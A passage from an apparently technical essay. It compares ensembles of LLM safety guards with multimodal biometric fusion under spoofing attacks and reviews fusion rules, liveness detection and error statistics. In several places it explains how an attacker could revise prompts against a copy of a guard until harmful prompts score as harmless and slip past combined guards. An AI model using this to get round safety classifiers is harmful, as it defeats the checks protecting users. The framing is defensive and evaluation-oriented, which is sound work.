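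Another of their experiments is closer to a stack of guards. They had 20 language models rate résumés, then simulated employers hiring for the same job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model's ratings and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers' choices were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With the language models, about 20% got none. An applicant rejected by all 20 employers corresponds to a harmful prompt that all 20 guards let through, although agreement about résumés may partly reflect real differences in the applicants' suitability.

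Kim and colleagues also found that a language model used to grade other models' answers overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. A developer who used a language model to label test prompts for guards would have the same problem. If the labelling model and the guards all classify a harmful prompt as harmless, the test records no error, and the guards' joint miss rate looks lower than it is.

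Majority voting can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote got 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Combining guards with the any-flag rule can avoid this loss, but it causes more false refusals.

### Correlation on inputs an attacker has chosen

The correlation between two guards' errors depends on the inputs as well as the guards. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of plainly worded harmful prompts and 90% of those disguised in a certain way, and that their misses are independent within each kind of prompt, so the correlation there is zero. If half the harmful prompts are plain and half are disguised, each guard misses 50% of them and both miss 41%, which makes the correlation 0.64. The guards haven't changed, but their errors are now correlated because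 the disguise makes the same prompts hard for both.

If every prompt is disguised, the correlation is zero again, but both guards miss 81% of them. A low correlation under attack is therefore reassuring only if at least one guard also has a low miss rate.

Conditions of use can affect joint failures even without an attacker. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four groups of three models. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous, especially when the models answered from memory or with a standard document search.

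Attackers also change which inputs the guards receive. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful prompts. An attacker who tries such prompts at random needs 100 attempts on average to get past both guards if their errors are independent, and about 18 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In this simple model, ordinary correlation affects how long the first success takes. After that, the attacker can reuse whatever worked, so the next prompts will resemble ones that both guards missed. Correlation measured on the original prompts is a poor guide to how the guards will perform on these.

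An attack can also make the guards' errors less correlated. Suppose it raises one guard's miss rate to 90% and leaves the other's at 10%. If their errors are independent on the attacker's prompts, both guards miss 9% of those prompts. Whether an attack on one guard also defeats another depends on what the two share, such as training data, a base model or the text they read. Ordinary traffic contains too few harmful prompts to show whether an attack would defeat both, and almost all the guards' errors on it are false refusals.

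The joint-miss formula holds for any inputs, including an attacker's, as long as the miss rates and the correlation come from those same inputs. The optimal rules for correlated verdicts make the stronger assumption that the detectors' joint behaviour is known and stays the same. As with error rates and score distributions, guards can roughly meet this condition on harmless traffic but not on inputs an attacker has chosen.

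## What happens when one biometric is spoofed

For years, biometric researchers shared Ross's view that combining traits protects a system because an impostor would have to fake all of them at once. Akhtar's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, points out that neither theory nor experiment supported this. The belief came from intuition and from combined systems making fewer mistakes with zero-effort impostors.

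*Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju, 2010) gives two reasons to doubt that combining biometrics makes a system harder to spoof. A system with more sensors has more points to attack, and an impostor may get in by attacking only some of them. *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) notes that the attacker can also choose the easiest trait to fake, such as a fingerprint when a usable one is available.

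The belief is closest to the truth for a system in which every matcher applies a strict threshold of its own and can reject the user by itself. Many systems add or multiply scores instead, so an excellent match on one trait can make up for a poor match on another. (A serial system that accepts some users after a single match doesn't even require that.)

### How one fake score carries the total past the threshold

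An example system combines a fingerprint matcher and a face matcher. Higher scores mean a better match. Each matcher's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two scores are independent for genuine users and for impostors.

| Matcher | Average score, genuine users | Average score, zero-effort impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Face | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The fingerprint matcher is the more accurate one, because its averages are four standard deviations apart and the face matcher's are only two.

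Under the sum rule, genuine users have an average total of 1.3 and zero-effort impostors 0.7. A threshold of about 1.01 rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts 1.4% of zero-effort impostors. Suppose an impostor presents a fake finger that scores 0.7, as the real one would, and their own face, which scores 0.4. The system accepts them because the total is 1.1. The face score is typical of an impostor, but the fake finger raises the total by 0.4, and the average zero-effort impostor is only 0.31 below the threshold. If fake fingers' scores vary as real ones do, 74% of such attempts succeed.

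The likelihood ratio rule is even easier to deceive here. Biometric papers put the genuine users' probability on top, so a high ratio favours acceptance. For bell curves of equal width, its logarithm is a weighted sum:

40 × (fingerprint score − 0.5) + 20 × (face score − 0.5).

Each weight is the gap between the two averages divided by the variance, so the fingerprint's weight is 0.4 / 0.01 = 40. A typical zero-effort impostor gets −8 − 2 = −10, where the −8 comes from the fingerprint. A fake finger changes the −8 to 8 and raises the total to 6, far above the threshold of 0.8 that rejects 2% of genuine users. This rule accepts only 0.8% of zero-effort impostors, fewer than the sum rule, but it accepts 88% of impostors with a fake finger. The fingerprint's weight is large because zero-effort impostors almost never score 0.7 on it, whereas impostors with a fake finger typically do.

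A perfect fake makes the fingerprint score useless as evidence, because attackers' scores then have the same distribution as genuine users' scores. The best possible rule against these attackers would ignore the fingerprint and use the face alone. At a 2% false rejection rate, it would accept 52% of them. The sum and likelihood ratio rules do worse because they still count the fingerprint match as evidence that the user is genuine. A fingerprint matcher alone would do worst, accepting 98%. A combined system can therefore be safer than the fingerprint matcher alone but less safe than the face matcher alone. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) similarly found in simulations that combined systems generally resisted spoofing better than single matchers, but not always.

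### The first experiments and their worst-case assumption

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, examined a combined face and fingerprint system after an attacker had successfully spoofed one of the two. They simulated fingerprint attacks, without making fake fingers, by giving impostors fingerprint scores with the same distribution as genuine users' scores and leaving their face scores unchanged. With weighted-sum and likelihood ratio fusion, the share of impostors accepted rose dramatically. The paper also proposed two fusion rules meant to resist such attacks.

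This simulation assumes the worst case, in which the attacker makes a perfect copy:

p(score, given a fake trait) = p(score, given the genuine trait).

The assumption is convenient because a designer needs only the scores already collected to build the system, and making convincing fakes is slow work.

Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010), in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, extended the question to three traits, using match scores from face, iris and fingerprint. They outlined a way to assess systems when an attacker spoofs only some of the traits. According to Akhtar's thesis, one fake could be enough to fool even a three-trait system. The thesis also credits this paper with the term "spoof false acceptance rate" (SFAR). Designers often set the threshold at the equal error rate, where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. Johnson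 and colleagues suggested setting it where the SFAR equals the false rejection rate instead, which lets in fewer spoofs but turns away more genuine users.

In the same year, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju reported that spoofing either the face or the fingerprint sharply increased false acceptances. Some of their tests used physical fake fingerprints, whose scores differed significantly from genuine scores. This was an early sign that the worst-case assumption, that a spoof scores like the genuine trait, might be unrealistic.

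In 2011, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, tested how good a fake has to be. They gave each attack a "fake strength" α between 0 and 1 and moved both the average and the standard deviation of the impostors' scores that fraction of the way towards the genuine users':

- average of fake scores = α × genuine average + (1 − α) × impostor average
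- standard deviation of fake scores = α × genuine standard deviation + (1 − α) × impostor standard deviation

A strength of 0 corresponds to a zero-effort impostor and a strength of 1 to the worst case. The scores came from a NIST collection covering 517 people, with one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person for each matcher. The researchers paired each of two face matchers with each index finger, making four systems, all using the likelihood ratio rule. They fitted and tested the rule on the same scores to separate the effect of spoofing from errors in estimating the distributions.

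In one system, with the threshold set to accept 1% of zero-effort impostors, the acceptance rate passed 50% once the fake fingerprints had a strength above 0.15. Acceptance also rose steeply in the other three systems. Such fakes still score much more like an impostor's finger than like the real one, but they succeed because the fingerprint matcher separates genuine and impostor scores so well. If the two averages are ten impostor standard deviations apart, a fake that scores 15% of the way from the impostor average to the genuine one is 1.5 standard deviations above the impostor average. The likelihood ratio climbs quickly in that range because ordinary impostors seldom reach it.

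Spoofing the face raised the rate more gradually, but the rate always exceeded 10% when the fake was strong enough. The strengths for the two traits aren't directly comparable, because a fake face of strength 0.5 isn't necessarily as hard to make as a fake finger of the same strength.

### What real fakes did

Simulated scores can't show whether anyone can make fakes that good. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) tested face and fingerprint systems with real fakes in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*. They confirmed that spoofing a single trait works, but found that the worst-case assumption can be too pessimistic.

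Akhtar's thesis, from the same research group, gives figures for such tests. The researchers made fake fingers from silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate with the owners' cooperation, which produces better copies than working from a print left on a surface. The fake faces included photographs shown on a laptop screen and personal pictures volunteered by 25 users, similar to what an attacker might find online. The faces and fingerprints came from different people, so the researchers paired them at random to create "virtual" users. They averaged the results over 25 runs. The table shows results for latex fingers and photographs on a screen, with thresholds set to accept 1% of zero-effort impostors. "Linear" is a weighted sum whose weights separate genuine users from impostors as well as possible.

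| Rule | False rejections | SFAR, real latex finger | SFAR, worst-case finger | SFAR, real screen photo | SFAR, worst-case face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.4% | 28.4% | 69.0% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Product | 5.2% | 63.2% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Linear | 5.1% | 64.9% | 95.1% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 64.9% | 95.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The worst-case assumption overstated the success rate of latex fingers by about 30 to 40 percentage points, but they still defeated three of the four rules most of the time. The error was larger for silicone fingers, which the last three rules accepted 19–21% of the time, compared with a worst-case prediction of about 96%.

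For faces, the assumption was nearly right when the photograph resembled the stored one. Displaying a photograph on a screen adds no flaws that matter to the face matcher, whereas a moulded finger usually lacks some of the ridge details that the fingerprint matcher compares. The volunteered pictures, which differed more from the stored ones, scored well below genuine faces.

An attacker who had fooled the fingerprint matcher gained little by also faking the face. Under the likelihood ratio rule, the SFAR rose only from 64.9% to 66.4%. The combined systems in the thesis resisted a double spoof better than either matcher alone resisted a single spoof, so the early belief that a second trait helps was right. But in a test with silicone fingers and screen photos, a likelihood ratio system that accepted only 0.31% of zero-effort impostors accepted 55% of those who faked both traits.

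The sum rule accepted far fewer latex fingers than the other rules, but it also rejected more than three times as many genuine users. At similar false rejection rates, most of that advantage disappears, and the sum rule is much weaker than the product rule against fake faces. With its threshold set to reject 10.0% of genuine users, the sum rule accepted 44.1% of latex fingers and 33.3% of screen photos. The product rule, set to reject 8.6% of genuine users, accepted 53.4% of latex fingers and 0.3% of screen photos.

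### Fake scores as random blends

If perfect copies are too pessimistic and making actual fakes is too slow, a designer needs a better simulation. The group first tried a simple mixture, in which each fake score lies a fixed fraction of the way from an impostor's score to a genuine one. This fitted some attacks poorly, because most fake fingers of a given kind score badly but a few score very well, and a fixed fraction can't reproduce that long tail.

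Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, made the fraction random:

fake score = α × (random genuine score) + (1 − α) × (random impostor score).

Here α is drawn afresh for each fake from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The designer chooses its average and standard deviation to match a kind of attack. The average is easy to estimate:

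average α = (average fake score − average impostor score) / (average genuine score − average impostor score).

If impostors average 0.3, genuine users 0.7 and fakes 0.46, the average α is 0.4. Biggio and colleagues fitted the model to nine sets of fakes and grouped them by "impact", the chance that α exceeds 0.5:

| Setting | Average α | Standard deviation of α | Impact | Fakes it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
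| Fingerprint, low | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.28% | Alginate; silicone made for a 2009 competition |
| Fingerprint, medium | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12.33% | Gelatin |
| Fingerprint, high | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35.67% | Latex; silicone made for a 2011 competition |
| Face, low | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% | Personal photos; 3D masks |
| Face, medium | 0.78 | 0.19 | 89.83% | Printed photos |
| Face, high | 0.91 | 0.11 | 98.75% | Photos on a screen |

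The spread of α matters as much as its average, because an attacker who can make several fakes and keep the best one benefits from a wide spread. High-impact fingerprints and low-impact faces have almost the same average α, but more than a third of the fingerprints get over halfway to a genuine score, and almost none of the faces do.

The paper also found that a given way of making fakes produced similar values of α across different sensors, matchers and groups of people. A designer can therefore apply the table's values to scores from a new system. The two kinds of silicone show that the material's name alone isn't enough to pick the right row.

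The researchers tested the model on newer fakes that they had not used to build it. The error rates of the attacked systems almost always fell within the range the model predicted. This is a fairly weak test, because the range covered everything from nearly useless fakes to nearly perfect ones.

### The standard rules at the same false rejection rate

The test on these newer fakes was also the fairest comparison of the rules, because every rule was set to reject the same share of genuine users, 2%. The fingerprints came from 500 fingers, and the fakes were made from materials such as gelatin, silicone and play-doh. The faces came from videos of 50 people, and the fakes were printed photos, some with the eyes cut out to imitate blinking, or videos played on a mobile device. As before, the researchers paired faces and fingers at random and averaged the results over 25 runs. Each attack faked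 only one trait. The experiment also included an ordinary trained classifier and several rules designed to account for spoofing.

| Rule | Zero-effort impostors accepted | SFAR, real fake finger | SFAR, real fake face | SFAR, simulated high-impact finger | SFAR, simulated high-impact face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% ± 14.4 | 15.3% ± 14.0 | 31.8% | 39.5% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% ± 15.9 | 4.9% ± 6.9 | 30.6% | 37.9% |
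| Linear | 0.0% | 25.8% ± 16.2 | 13.2% ± 13.5 | 33.7% | 42.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% ± 21.6 | 3.1% ± 4.6 | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% ± 25.6 | 9.3% ± 13.8 | 51.6% | 58.2% |

In a conventional test, the first four rules would have looked equally good and almost perfect. When attackers spoofed the fingerprint, the same systems at the same thresholds let in 23% to 38% of them.

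The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the 25 runs. They are very large, so the differences between the sum, product and linear rules against fake fingers mean little. The likelihood ratio rule's disadvantage against fake fingers is also less certain than the averages suggest, although it fits the numerical example, where that rule was worse than the sum against a fake finger and better against a fake face. The minimum rule's SFAR is higher than those of the sum, product and linear rules by more than its own standard deviation. The runs reused the same people in new pairings, so they give little evidence of how the results would change with other people, sensors or fakes.

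The product rule did well against both attacks. Because it multiplies scores, a poor match on the impostor's real trait shrinks the benefit of the fake. In the example, a fake finger scoring 0.7 and a real face scoring 0.4 have a product of 0.28, compared with 0.42 for a typical genuine user. Biggio and colleagues caution that such a fixed rule works well only when the scores happen to have a suitable distribution.

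#### Why the strictest rule did worst

Applied to match scores, the minimum rule is the biometric AND rule with a shared threshold: it accepts a user only if both scores clear that threshold. It therefore rejects a genuine user whenever either score is low. To keep false rejections at 2%, the operator has to lower the threshold until even poor captures of the weaker trait pass. Many impostors' own faces then pass too, so those impostors need to spoof only the other trait.

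In the two-trait example, the shared threshold has to drop to about 0.39, slightly below the average impostor's face score, so 53% of impostors pass the face check without a disguise. If the fake fingers are mediocre, with an average score 40% of the way from an impostor's to a genuine user's, about 75% of them score above 0.39, and 40% of the attackers pass both checks. The sum rule accepts only 14.5% of the same attackers and the likelihood ratio rule 16%, because both require a much higher finger score to make up for a low face score.

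With perfect fakes, the order reverses. The minimum rule accepts 53% of attackers, compared with 74% for the sum and 88% for the likelihood ratio, because it gives no extra weight to a very high score. The ranking in the 2016 experiment therefore depends partly on the quality of the fakes, which had an average α of about 0.32 for fingerprints.

The 2016 result also depends on the shared threshold. If the example system instead requires 0.45 for the fingerprint and 0.38 for the face, it still rejects 2% of genuine users, but it accepts 31% of attackers with mediocre fakes rather than 40%. NIST's earlier comparison converted each matcher's scores to false acceptance rates before applying the all-must-accept rule, and the rule usually ranked near the top, although the comparison included no spoofing. So the 2016 result is evidence against using one threshold for unequal matchers, not against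 letting any one matcher reject a user.

#### Why fooling the better matcher did more damage

All five rules accepted fake fingers more often than fake faces. The fingerprint matcher was more accurate than the face matcher, so the system had relied mainly on it to reject impostors. Once a fake finger fooled that matcher, the system had to rely on face scores, which overlap more between impostors and genuine users. An attacker with a fake face still had to get their own finger past the better matcher. The contrast was greatest for the likelihood ratio rule, which accepted 37.8% of fake fingers and 3.1% of fake faces, as one would expect from a rule that weights each matcher by how well it separates impostors from genuine users.

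The quality of the fake matters as well as the matcher's accuracy. In the simulated high-impact attacks, fake faces did more damage than fake fingers under every rule because their average α was 0.91, compared with 0.40 for fake fingers. An attacker choosing a target has to consider both how much the system relies on a matcher and how closely a fake can imitate the real trait.

### From fake fingers to adversarially written prompts

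In a guard ensemble, the equivalent of an excellent fake is a harmful prompt that receives a very low harm score from one guard. The 2016 comparison applies most directly as a testing method. After adding a guard under the any-flag rule, a developer has to raise the thresholds until the false refusal rate returns to its earlier level before measuring the attacks again. The result can be quite different at the very low false refusal rates that chatbot services need.

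If a strong guard replaces the fingerprint matcher in the example, a weak guard replaces the face matcher, and false refusals are held at 0.1%, the likelihood ratio rule misses 8% of plainly worded harmful prompts. Suppose an attacker then finds a way to write harmful prompts that the strong guard scores just like harmless ones, while the weak guard's scores stay the same. The rule misses 98.6% of these prompts. The weak guard alone would miss 86%, and no rule could do better at that false refusal rate. The weak guard works as well as before, but it can catch very little by itself under such a strict limit on false refusals.

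The likelihood of such an attack depends on how well the worst-case assumption fits guards, and there are reasons to think it fits them better than fingerprints. A fake finger loses detail in the mould and again on the sensor, whereas text reaches the guard exactly as the attacker wrote it. An attacker who can observe a guard's scores, or run a copy of it, can keep revising the text until it scores as harmless. The outcome could even be worse than the worst case in the biometric papers, where fake scores are no better overall than genuine ones, because an optimized prompt could score as more harmless than most harmless prompts.

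Attackers also face limits. The prompt must still get the protected model to do what the attacker wants, and the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made the model noticeably less accurate. Many attackers see only whether the system refused, and can't tell which guard was responsible. A guard that reads the response or the model's internal states is also harder to steer than one that reads the prompt, since the attacker controls its input only indirectly. Developers have to measure whether optimized prompts score like harmless ones on a given guard.

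Ordinary held-out tests won't provide that measurement, because an adaptive attacker changes the distribution of inputs. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) recommends a "what-if" analysis instead. The designer specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system (including any feedback it gives) and which parts of the input the attacker can alter, then simulates attacks under those assumptions.

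The early spoofing experiments suggest a simple test for guards that doesn't require writing an attack. A developer can take stored scores for harmful prompts, replace one guard's scores with those it gave to randomly chosen harmless prompts, and count how many harmful prompts the ensemble would now admit at its usual threshold. Repeating this for each guard shows which one the system depends on most. Using blends of the harmful and harmless scores instead shows how the miss rate grows as an attack improves, although the values of α measured for latex or printed photos have no meaning for text.

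Such a simulation assumes that deceiving one detector leaves the others' scores unchanged. The biometric experiments met this condition almost by design, since a fake finger doesn't alter the impostor's face and the researchers had paired faces with fingers at random. The assumption doesn't hold for guards that read the same prompt, because rewriting it to lower one guard's score changes the text the others read. Their scores may also fall, which makes the attack more effective than the simulation predicts, or they may rise because the prompt looks stranger.

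## Fusion rules and detectors designed against spoofing

The ordinary likelihood ratio gives a lot of weight to a good fingerprint match because zero-effort impostors almost never produce one. But a fake fingerprint can also match well, and biometric researchers have tried to correct for this in two ways. Spoof-aware fusion rules allow for the possibility that an impostor presents a fake. Liveness detectors check the trait itself for signs that it is artificial, and the system combines their output with the match scores.

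### Counting spoofs among the impostors

The ordinary rule calculates the probability of the scores for an impostor, the bottom half of the ratio, from zero-effort impostors alone. A spoof-aware rule replaces it with a mixture over the matchers that an impostor might attack. For a fingerprint score s₁ and a face score s₂:

p(s₁, s₂ | impostor) = π₀ p_I(s₁) p_I(s₂) + π₁ p_F(s₁) p_I(s₂) + π₂ p_I(s₁) p_F(s₂) + π₁₂ p_F(s₁) p_F(s₂)

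Here p_I is a matcher's score distribution for zero-effort impostors, and p_F is its distribution for fakes. The weights are the probabilities that an impostor fakes nothing, only the finger, only the face, or both. Each extra matcher doubles the number of terms, so seven matchers require 128 terms.

Biggio and colleagues showed that several rules fit this formula and differ in how they model a fake's score:

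- Extended: a fake scores exactly like the genuine trait. Rodrigues and colleagues proposed this version in 2009.
- Uniform: every score is equally likely for a fake. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed it in 2011 for designers who know nothing about future attacks.
- Blended-score: a fake's score is a random blend of a genuine score and an impostor's, with the settings for high-impact fakes.

The designer also has to choose the weights. Rodrigues and colleagues started from the chance r that an impostor attempts a spoof, divided evenly among the three possible sets of targets, and the chance cᵢ that a spoof of matcher i fails. An impostor can fool only the fingerprint matcher by attacking it alone and succeeding, or by attacking both and failing on the face. This gives

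π₁ = (r/3)(1 − c₁) + (r/3)(1 − c₁)c₂ = (r/3)(1 − c₁)(1 + c₂).

If r is 30%, c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.8, then 9% of impostors fool only the fingerprint matcher, 3% fool only the face matcher and 1% fool both.

### What a wrong guess costs

The example system with a strong fingerprint matcher and a weaker face matcher shows what the extended rule changes. Suppose the designer expects half of impostors to fake nothing, a quarter to fake the finger and a quarter the face. Let A and B be the ordinary likelihood ratios of the finger and face scores. The ordinary rule uses A × B, and the extended rule uses

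4 / (2/(AB) + 1/A + 1/B).

The extended ratio can never exceed 4B, however well the finger matches. An impostor with a perfect fake finger and their own typical face has A = 2,981 for the finger and B = 0.135 for the face. The ordinary ratio is then 403, but the extended ratio is only 0.54.

With both thresholds set to reject 2% of genuine users, the two rules accept these shares of impostors:

| Impostors | Ordinary likelihood ratio | Extended |
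|---|---|---|
| Perfect fake finger | 88% | 58% |
| Mediocre fake finger (40% of the way to a genuine score, on average) | 16% | 22% |
| No fake | 0.8% | 2% |

The extended rule is much safer against the attack it was designed to stop, but it does worse on genuine users and ordinary impostors. It needs a low threshold to avoid rejecting genuine users whose faces scan badly, and that threshold lets in some impostors with two middling scores.

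The 2016 experiment by Biggio and colleagues shows the same problem with actual fake fingerprints and faces. They gave all three spoof-aware ratios the weights used in the example. They also trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary, once on ordinary scores and once after replacing some impostors' scores with simulated high-impact fakes. Every rule rejected 2% of genuine users. The last two columns give the share of all impostors accepted if half fake nothing, a quarter fake a fingerprint and a quarter fake a face.

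| Rule | Zero-effort impostors accepted | SFAR, real fake finger | SFAR, real fake face | All impostors, real fakes | All impostors, simulated high-impact fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Extended | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Uniform | 0.1% | 47.4% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 25.3% |
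| Blended-score | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.0% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 25.7% |
| Support vector machine trained with fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 9.3% | 14.0% |

The extended and uniform rules accepted more fake fingers than the ordinary likelihood ratio they were meant to improve on. The blended-score rule did better than the ordinary ratio, but the plain product rule, which doesn't account for attacks, had the lowest overall acceptance rate for actual fake fingers.

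Training with simulated fakes helped the support vector machine most against the attacks it had trained for. A designer choosing a rule from the simulations would have picked the support vector machine, but its overall rate against the real fakes, which were milder than the simulated ones, was somewhat higher than the product rule's. At the measured rates, the trained machine lets in fewer spoofs than the product rule only if more than about 72% of spoofing attempts use a fake finger. Its result for fake faces is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 29.5 percentage points across the 25 runs.

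Biggio and colleagues attribute the product rule's success to the shape of the region it accepts, which happened to fit closely around the genuine users' scores. Spoof-aware rules are designed to produce such a region. But a tighter fit reduces accuracy when nobody is spoofing, and under that condition the standard rules (apart from the minimum) generally made fewer errors. The loss looks small in the table, at most 0.4% of zero-effort impostors, although it could matter for a high-security door.

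Each of these rules is optimal only if impostors' scores follow its mixture model. *Multimodal Anti-spoofing in Biometric Recognition Systems* (Fumera, Marcialis and colleagues, 2014) similarly reports that most measures against multimodal spoofing were special fusion rules based on assumptions about the scores fakes receive.

For guards, the mixture belongs on the harmful side. Suppose a deceived guard scores harmful prompts just as it scores harmless ones. With the same weights and two guards whose ordinary likelihood ratios are Λ₁ and Λ₂, the combined ratio becomes

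½Λ₁Λ₂ + ¼Λ₁ + ¼Λ₂.

If an attacker lowers Λ₁ to 0.001 while Λ₂ stays at 1,000, the ordinary product is 1 and the mixture gives about 250. If 1% of traffic is harmful and missing a harmful prompt is as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking requires a ratio of 99, so only the mixture blocks the prompt. The mixture prevents one guard's very low score from cancelling the other's evidence, but it also blocks a harmless prompt that one guard badly misjudges, even if the other guard is right.

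### Asking whether the trait is real

A liveness detector checks for signs that a sample comes from a live person or a fake, so its designers don't need to guess how fakes will score on the matcher. Some fingerprint systems measure pulse, perspiration or blood pressure. Others look for missing detail or unusual texture in the image. Face systems can check for the texture of a print or screen, or for a face and background that move together, as they do when someone holds up a photograph.

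Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, in *Anti-spoofing in action*, point out that the matcher and the liveness detector have conflicting criteria:

| Who is at the sensor | Matcher | Liveness detector | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Zero-effort impostor | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Impostor with a good fake | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Only genuine users should pass both the matcher and the spoof detector, so the obvious rule is to reject anyone who fails either one, which is the any-flag rule. Adding the scores is less natural because a strong match can offset clear signs of a fake, and a live face can offset a poor match.

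#### Gating, adding scores and training on both

A spoof detector used as a gate can reject a single trait instead of the whole person. A 2011 design by Marasco and colleagues combined three fingerprint matchers with a face matcher. The system dropped the match score of any trait that looked fake and fused the rest, so a genuine user who triggered a false alarm lost one score but could still be accepted on the others.

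Marasco, Ding and Ross (2012), in *Combining match scores with liveness values in a fingerprint verification system*, compared several ways of combining the match and liveness scores for a single fingerprint. They ran the detectors in sequence, trained a classifier on both scores, and used a Bayesian network, which models how the two scores depend on each other. According to Wild and colleagues, the network did best, but taking liveness into account still reduced accuracy. Chingovska and colleagues consider it a limitation that the design assumed spoofs among the enrolled samples.

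Chingovska and colleagues ran their own comparison on faces from 50 people, with attacks using printed photos, photos on a screen and videos. Their face matcher was excellent by ordinary standards, accepting 0.05% of zero-effort impostors and rejecting 0.24% of genuine users, but it accepted 91.54% of spoofs. They paired it with three liveness detectors, two of which are shown in the table. "Ordinary error" is the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates when nobody spoofs.

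| Fusion | Ordinary error, texture detector | SFAR, texture detector | Ordinary error, motion detector | SFAR, motion detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 0.14% | 91.54% | 0.14% | 91.54% |
| Gate | 6.46% | 4.00% | 4.74% | 11.78% |
| Sum of scores | 7.79% | 3.62% | 10.31% | 9.1% |
| Logistic regression | 2.75% | 9.02% | 2.26% | 35.34% |
| Logistic regression with a curved boundary | 1.48% | 13.67% | 1.75% | 39.61% |

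Every combination stopped most of the spoofs but considerably reduced ordinary accuracy. The gate can't accept more zero-effort impostors than the matcher alone, which accepts 0.05%, so nearly all of the gate's 6.46% error must come from false rejections. With the texture detector, it turned away about 13% of genuine users.

The curved logistic rule rejected only 1.82% of them, but it accepted 1.14% of zero-effort impostors, over 20 times as many as the matcher alone. These impostors present a live face, which raises their fused score.

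These figures don't show which rule is best. The gate used each detector's equal-error threshold, while the score-based rules used one threshold chosen on genuine users and zero-effort impostors, without any spoofs, so some of the difference in spoofs accepted comes from the thresholds. A fair comparison would test the rules at the same false rejection rate, as Biggio and colleagues did.

#### Five traits and five chances of a false alarm

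Wild and colleagues tested a larger system that combined four fingers and a face for 85 "virtual" users. Its liveness detectors were about 84–85% accurate. When the system rejected a user after any single liveness alarm, false alarms from the five traits added up, and the equal error rate was about 22%.

Their alternative plots each trait as a point whose coordinates are its match score and its liveness score. The system then:

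1. finds the median point, which minimizes the total distance to the five points,
2. discards any point too far from it,
3. averages the rest, and
4. uses logistic regression to turn the average into one score.

The table compares this method with two rules that use match scores only. It shows equal error rates for different numbers of spoofed traits:

| Rule | None spoofed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All 5 |
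|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of match scores | 0% | 2.32% | 5.71% | 7.52% | 10.38% | 12.24% |
| Median match score | 0.42% | 0.87% | 1.20% | 3.91% | 6.74% | 10.03% |
| Joint filtering of match and liveness | 0.47% | 0.81% | 1.16% | 1.39% | 1.71% | 1.81% |

The median alone works well against one or two fakes because their scores are outliers. Once three of the five traits are fake, the median reflects the fake majority. The joint method's advantage in that case must come mostly from the liveness scores. It used the same imperfect detectors as the gate, but a single weak alarm no longer decided the outcome.

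The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gate because Wild and colleagues report its results at only one liveness threshold, and because the joint method had learned its boundary from examples with one and two spoofs. Also, 85 users are too few to measure small error rates precisely.

Match scores can also help the liveness detector, because fakes usually match less well than genuine traits. In one test by Wild and colleagues, taking the match score into account lowered the liveness detector's equal error rate from 18.36% to 13.86%.

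### How the liveness detector's errors enter the total

Micheletto, Marcialis and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprint recognition with embedded software-based presentation attacks detection*, worked out what a gate does to a matcher's error rates. Let b be the share of live fingers that the liveness detector wrongly flags and a the share of fakes that it misses. Then:

- genuine users accepted = matcher's rate × (1 − b)
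- zero-effort impostors accepted = matcher's rate × (1 − b)
- spoofs accepted = matcher's rate × a

The order of the two checks makes no difference. The formulas assume that the match and liveness results are independent among live fingers, and also among fake ones. Micheletto and colleagues checked this with the detectors entered in the 2017 and 2019 rounds of LivDet, a fingerprint liveness competition. The largest gap between predicted and measured rates was 1.88 percentage points, but the formulas failed for entries that combined matching and liveness in some other way.

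The factor 1 − b can substantially reduce the share of genuine users a system accepts. When the winning detector of 2019 was set to miss 1% of fakes, it wrongly flagged 5.00% of live fingers on one sensor and 14.03% on another. If the matcher accepts 99% of genuine users, the whole system accepts 94% on the first sensor and 85% on the second. Relaxing the detector on the second sensor until it flagged only 1% of live fingers raised the share of fakes it missed to 40.95%.

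Whether the gate is worthwhile therefore depends on how common spoofing is. Micheletto and colleagues let w be the share of impostor attempts that use a fake, and calculate the overall false acceptance rate as

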